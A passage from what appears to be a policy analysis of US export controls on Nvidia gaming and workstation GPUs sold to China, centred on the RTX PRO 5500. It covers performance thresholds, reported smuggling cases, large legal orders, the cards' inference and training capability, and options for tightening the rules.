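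Both Stan and The News International (*China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster*, 2026) call the card "export-compliant" and contrast it with the H200 and with the B300, a newer data-center chip that US rules keep out of China. The legal basis is almost certainly Note 2, which also exempts the RTX 5090 D. NAC requires a separate notification for each end user, so it would be poorly suited to sales on this scale.

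Nvidia can design the card to stay within Note 2's speed limit. It is less certain that the card meets the other condition, that it not be designed or marketed for data centers, because of Nvidia's own choices. The card has display outputs, as a workstation card should, but 中华网 reported that Nvidia describes it as designed for rack-mounted workstations, to speed up AI agents and physical simulation as well as graphics. Rack-mounted workstations are often kept in a server room while their users connect from elsewhere. The card can also be split into two isolated 42 GB halves, which is useful mainly when several people or programs share it.

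BIS could conclude from the same description that the card is for data centers. Density would then count, and on a 750-square-millimeter die, any TPP of 4,440 or more gives a density of at least 5.92. A card with a TPP of 4,750 would therefore fall under 3A090.a, and an exporter could not use NAC to send it to China.

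## Are these cards used for AI in China, and should the rule change?

Chinese companies use large numbers of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards for AI, and most of the purchases on record seem to be legal. A separate trade, probably smaller, diverts RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s to China without the permission that US law requires. Better enforcement could reduce this diversion but would not affect the legal purchases. To stop those, BIS would have to change the rule, reject a card's classification, or tell Nvidia directly that the card needs a license.

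### Controlled cards that reach China anyway

In November 2023, just as the RTX 4090 came under export controls, Wccftech and other hardware sites reported that Chinese workshops were moving the card's processor and memory to a slimmer board with a blower fan, so that several cards could fit side by side in a server. Gamers have little use for such a card, so the reports are good evidence of demand from AI users. They are weaker evidence that buyers were evading the controls, because China had imported the RTX 4090 legally for a year and dealers still had stock.

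Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel that reviews PC hardware, provided stronger evidence in its August 2025 film *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*. The channel's host, Steve Burke, interviewed people who buy, broker, repair and use restricted Nvidia products. The film shows that controlled cards were still on sale in China long after the ban, but it can't show how many, since traders who agree to talk on camera are not a representative sample.

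Nvidia has argued that building data centers from smuggled products is a losing proposition because the company services only authorized ones. The lack of service is less of an obstacle for gaming cards, which fit in ordinary computers and run on drivers that anyone can download.

US prosecutors have also brought cases. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), a three-count indictment charges him with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million of this from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024.

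No court has ruled on these allegations. The FBI also alleges that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government, but prosecutors have not proven this, as Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) pointed out.

Press accounts of the indictment mention the gaming cards. Connor (2026) names them in the headline, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*. *突发，38岁CEO 走私英伟达GPU被抓，涉案超20亿* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, lists them alongside two data-center chips, the A100 and H100.

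But gaming cards may be only a small part of the $300 million. 凤凰网 names the chip in two of the purchases it describes. Both were for H100 servers, 27 for about $7.6 million and 100 for more than $22 million. A third shipment, of 92 servers, was worth about $13 million, or roughly $141,000 per server, far more than a machine with eight gaming cards would normally cost.

It is also unclear whether the RTX 5090 was involved, because Kovar and Prokerala describe conduct in 2023 and 2024, and the card went on sale in January 2025. 凤凰网 gives a longer period, until at least August 2026, but the card could only have been involved in the later part of it.

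Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

### Legal purchases

Legal purchases are much larger. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. The report, which Tom's Hardware summarized in *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* (2026), relies on industry insiders. China's own production of AI chips had doubled that year but still fell short of what its biggest technology companies wanted.

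If all the cards were outside 3A090, each had a TPP below 4,800, so a million of them would have less total TPP than about 304,000 H100s:

1,000,000 × 4,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 304,000

This is a ceiling, since many of the cards were probably slower.

A week later, Reuters reported much bigger orders for the RTX PRO 5500, which Nvidia has not yet begun to deliver. BNN Bloomberg's version of the story, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter who put the three companies' orders at more than 3 million cards. Total orders from China had passed 6 million. According to Stan's summary of the same story, the companies want the cards mainly for inference, which means running a finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot's users.

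Nvidia will probably deliver far fewer cards than buyers have ordered. One source told Reuters that it might supply only 5 to 10 percent of the quantities requested. For the three companies, that would mean roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. If the card's TPP is about 4,750, as seems likely, these cards would have the same total TPP as 45,000 to 90,000 H100s. The 6 million figure may also overstate real demand, because buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

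Chinese companies rushed to order the card mainly because computing power remained scarce and, as Stan reported, they had lost hope of soon getting something better. The card itself explains little of the demand. According to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* (2026), its specifications suggest performance similar to that of the RTX 6000D, which sold poorly in China a year earlier.

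The Chinese government's position also changed. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D. A year later, the industry ministry asked the same two companies how many RTX PRO 5500s they planned to buy. *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (The News International, 2026) relayed a report that regulators had signaled they would approve the purchases. For at least part of this period, China restricted the trade more tightly than the United States did.

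### What the cards can do

Inference suits these cards fairly well. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory size determines whether the model fits and memory bandwidth limits how fast it runs. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. It fits on one RTX PRO 5500, and the maximum speed for a single user is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model:

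RTX PRO 5500: 1,398 ÷ 70 ≈ 20 tokens per second

H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69 tokens per second

The H200 is about three and a half times faster, but 20 tokens per second is still faster than most people read. An operator can also serve many users at once, because each pass through memory can produce one token per user.

Song, Mi and colleagues (2023), at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested their *PowerInfer* software on a PC with one RTX 4090 gaming card. The software keeps the most frequently used parts of a model on the card and leaves the rest to the PC's main processor. The PC averaged about 13 tokens per second and reached about 29 at best, across several models, some too big for the card's memory. In one comparison it was only 18 percent slower than an A100. The method depends on models in which most of the network stays inactive for any given token, and the tests are closer to one person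 using a PC than to a busy commercial service.

Large training runs are much harder. A standard training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and the running averages that guide later corrections, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,120 GB before it processes any data. The table shows how many cards it takes just to hold the model. The RTX PRO 5500 is assumed to have the same PCIe 5.0 connector as Nvidia's other workstation cards of this generation.

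| Card | Cards to run the model (70 GB) | Cards to train it (1,120 GB) | Link to other cards, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 or 4090 D | 3 | 47 | 64 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 1 | 14 | 128 |
| H200 | 1 | 8 | 900 |

The last column is usually the bigger problem. In the simplest form of training on many chips, each chip works on different data, then they all combine their corrections. For a model with 13 billion parameters, each chip has to send about 52 GB at every step. An RTX 4090, which can send 32 GB per second, needs at least 1.6 seconds for this, and an H200 needs about 0.12 seconds. The chips may sit idle for much of that time.

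Engineers can partly avoid the problem. A team led from Tsinghua University (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama models on 64 RTX 4090s with a system called *MEPipe*. Each card holds a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next card, which requires far less communication than combining corrections across all the cards. The team also split each text into slices to save memory. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the cards used 35 percent of their peak arithmetic capacity for useful work. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s. The Tsinghua team calculated that its cluster was 2.5 times as cost-effective as one built from A100s.

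This is evidence that gaming cards are useful for training, but it covers only a small cluster and a modest model. Even if each card performed a generous 100 trillion useful operations per second, 64 cards would need about 190 years for the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that went into Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. A company with 150,000 cards could do the same arithmetic in about a month if their slow links could supply data fast enough, but a test on 64 cards doesn't show whether that is possible.

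### The case for keeping the carve-out

Nvidia thinks the rule already covers too much. Responding to the news about the RTX PRO 5500, a company spokesperson criticized "outdated US export controls" on gaming products that are nearly half a decade old, according to The News International. The spokesperson presumably meant the RTX 4090, released in 2022. In January 2025, Nvidia similarly objected to the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on technology already common in gaming PCs.

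This argument has some merit. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, up from 3,120 for its predecessor, the RTX 4080. At that rate, Nvidia's second-tier gaming card would reach the 4,800 threshold in about two more generations. Still, a card doesn't become less useful for AI because faster ones exist. Whether the threshold is outdated depends on whether the US wants to limit China's total computing power or only keep China well behind the best available hardware.

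The argument about gamers is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia can limit a card's AI performance without much harm to its gaming performance, as the RTX 5090 D shows. Revenue is not a very strong argument at the moment either. Reuters' sources expect Nvidia to use most of its 2027 manufacturing capacity for Rubin, its next data-center platform. While capacity is this scarce, Nvidia could probably sell whatever it made in place of cards for China, though the revenue argument would be stronger in a slump.

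The best argument for the carve-out is that BIS was mainly worried about training advanced models, and Chinese companies want these cards mainly for inference, so the rule is working as intended. Critics have two good replies. First, a company that moves its chatbot to workstation cards frees its data-center chips for training. Second, developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Producing those attempts is inference, so cards that are poor at conventional training can still help build a better model.

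### Using specifications alone

The RTX PRO 5500 orders complicate the test of intended use. If Nvidia knowingly supplies hundreds of thousands of these workstation cards to cloud companies for inference, it will be harder for it to argue that it doesn't market the card for data centers.

BIS could drop the test and judge every chip by its specifications. Exporters would no longer have to interpret a maker's purpose, and a new data sheet could not change a chip's status. But BIS would have to decide which of the present thresholds to apply to everyone. If it applied the data-center thresholds, the controls would reach well into the ordinary gaming market. The RTX 4070, which cost $599 at its launch in 2023, has a TPP of about 1,865 and a die of 294 square millimeters:

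1,865 ÷ 294 ≈ 6.3

That is above 5.92, so the card would fall under 3A090.a. If BIS instead applied the consumer threshold to all chips, data-center chips with a TPP below 4,800 would no longer fall under 3A090, and Chinese companies could buy them in bulk. BIS introduced performance density to prevent that workaround. A single threshold between the two would be simpler than the present rule, but it would restrict some gaming cards and exempt some server chips.

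### Limits on memory

Another option is to keep the carve-out and add a limit on memory bandwidth, which matters a lot for inference. In July 2025 a group of national-security experts and former officials, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, used this reasoning to oppose sales of the H20, arguing that the chip was especially good at inference despite its low TPP. The H20 is a data-center chip, but the argument applies to any card with fast memory.

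BIS may already enforce such a limit privately, at about 1,400 GB per second. If so, publishing it would make the rule clearer but change little, because Nvidia has designed the RTX PRO 5500 to run at 1,398. BIS would have to set a lower limit to cover that card, and a limit of 1,300 would also cover the RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card that runs at 1,344.

Memory size would separate the two products better. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 GB, while even the RTX 5090 has only 32 GB, and few games need more. A limit of, say, 48 GB would not affect current gaming cards and would make it harder to run large models on a single card. It would also hurt film studios, engineers and scientists, who buy workstation cards partly for their memory. Chinese workshops have also added memory to RTX 4090s, which a limit on the original product would not prevent.

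### Checking where cards go and who uses them

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips under 3A090 and related entries to include location verification. This could help against diversion by letting a seller find out that an RTX 5090 sold to a company in Malaysia was in China. Because the bill covers chips by their export classification, it could also put location checks in the gaming PCs of private buyers in Europe or Japan. It would not affect the RTX PRO 5500 if that card is outside 3A090, and in any case Nvidia would already know that the card was in China.

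Nvidia has opposed mandatory tracking features and kill switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them. It has since developed optional software that lets data-center operators check where their chips are. The software is useful to honest customers but will not catch smugglers, who can decline to install it.

For legal purchases, BIS could control how the cards are used instead of controlling the cards themselves. Its November 2026 rule already does this for large data centers, but only for chips in 3A090 and related entries. If BIS extended that rule's 12,000,000 TPP threshold to uncontrolled cards in China, about 2,500 RTX PRO 5500s would reach it. ByteDance would need a license, but gamers and small studios would not be affected.

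Enforcement would be difficult. BIS gets no notifications for uncontrolled cards and can't easily inspect a Chinese data center, so it would depend on sellers to recognize large buyers, including those that split their orders among several companies. Sellers already dislike this role. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia has warned customers the November rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

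### The response in Washington

Congress is paying more attention to Nvidia than at any time since the controls began, though mostly because of other products. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, reported in November that lawmakers wanted tighter limits and closer oversight of the Commerce Department. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal opened an inquiry into H200 sales to China and told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia's license applications. If the RTX PRO 5500 needs no license, those records will not include an application for it, but the letter also covers the department's communications with Nvidia.

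The December 3 hearing had a similar emphasis. The chairman, Tim Scott, opened with smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access to chips abroad (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not mention legal sales of gaming or workstation cards.

Commerce does not appear to have said publicly whether it agrees that the RTX PRO 5500 is outside 3A090. Senators may be able to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17, when the Banking Committee wants him to testify. According to Mollman and Feldman, the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily.
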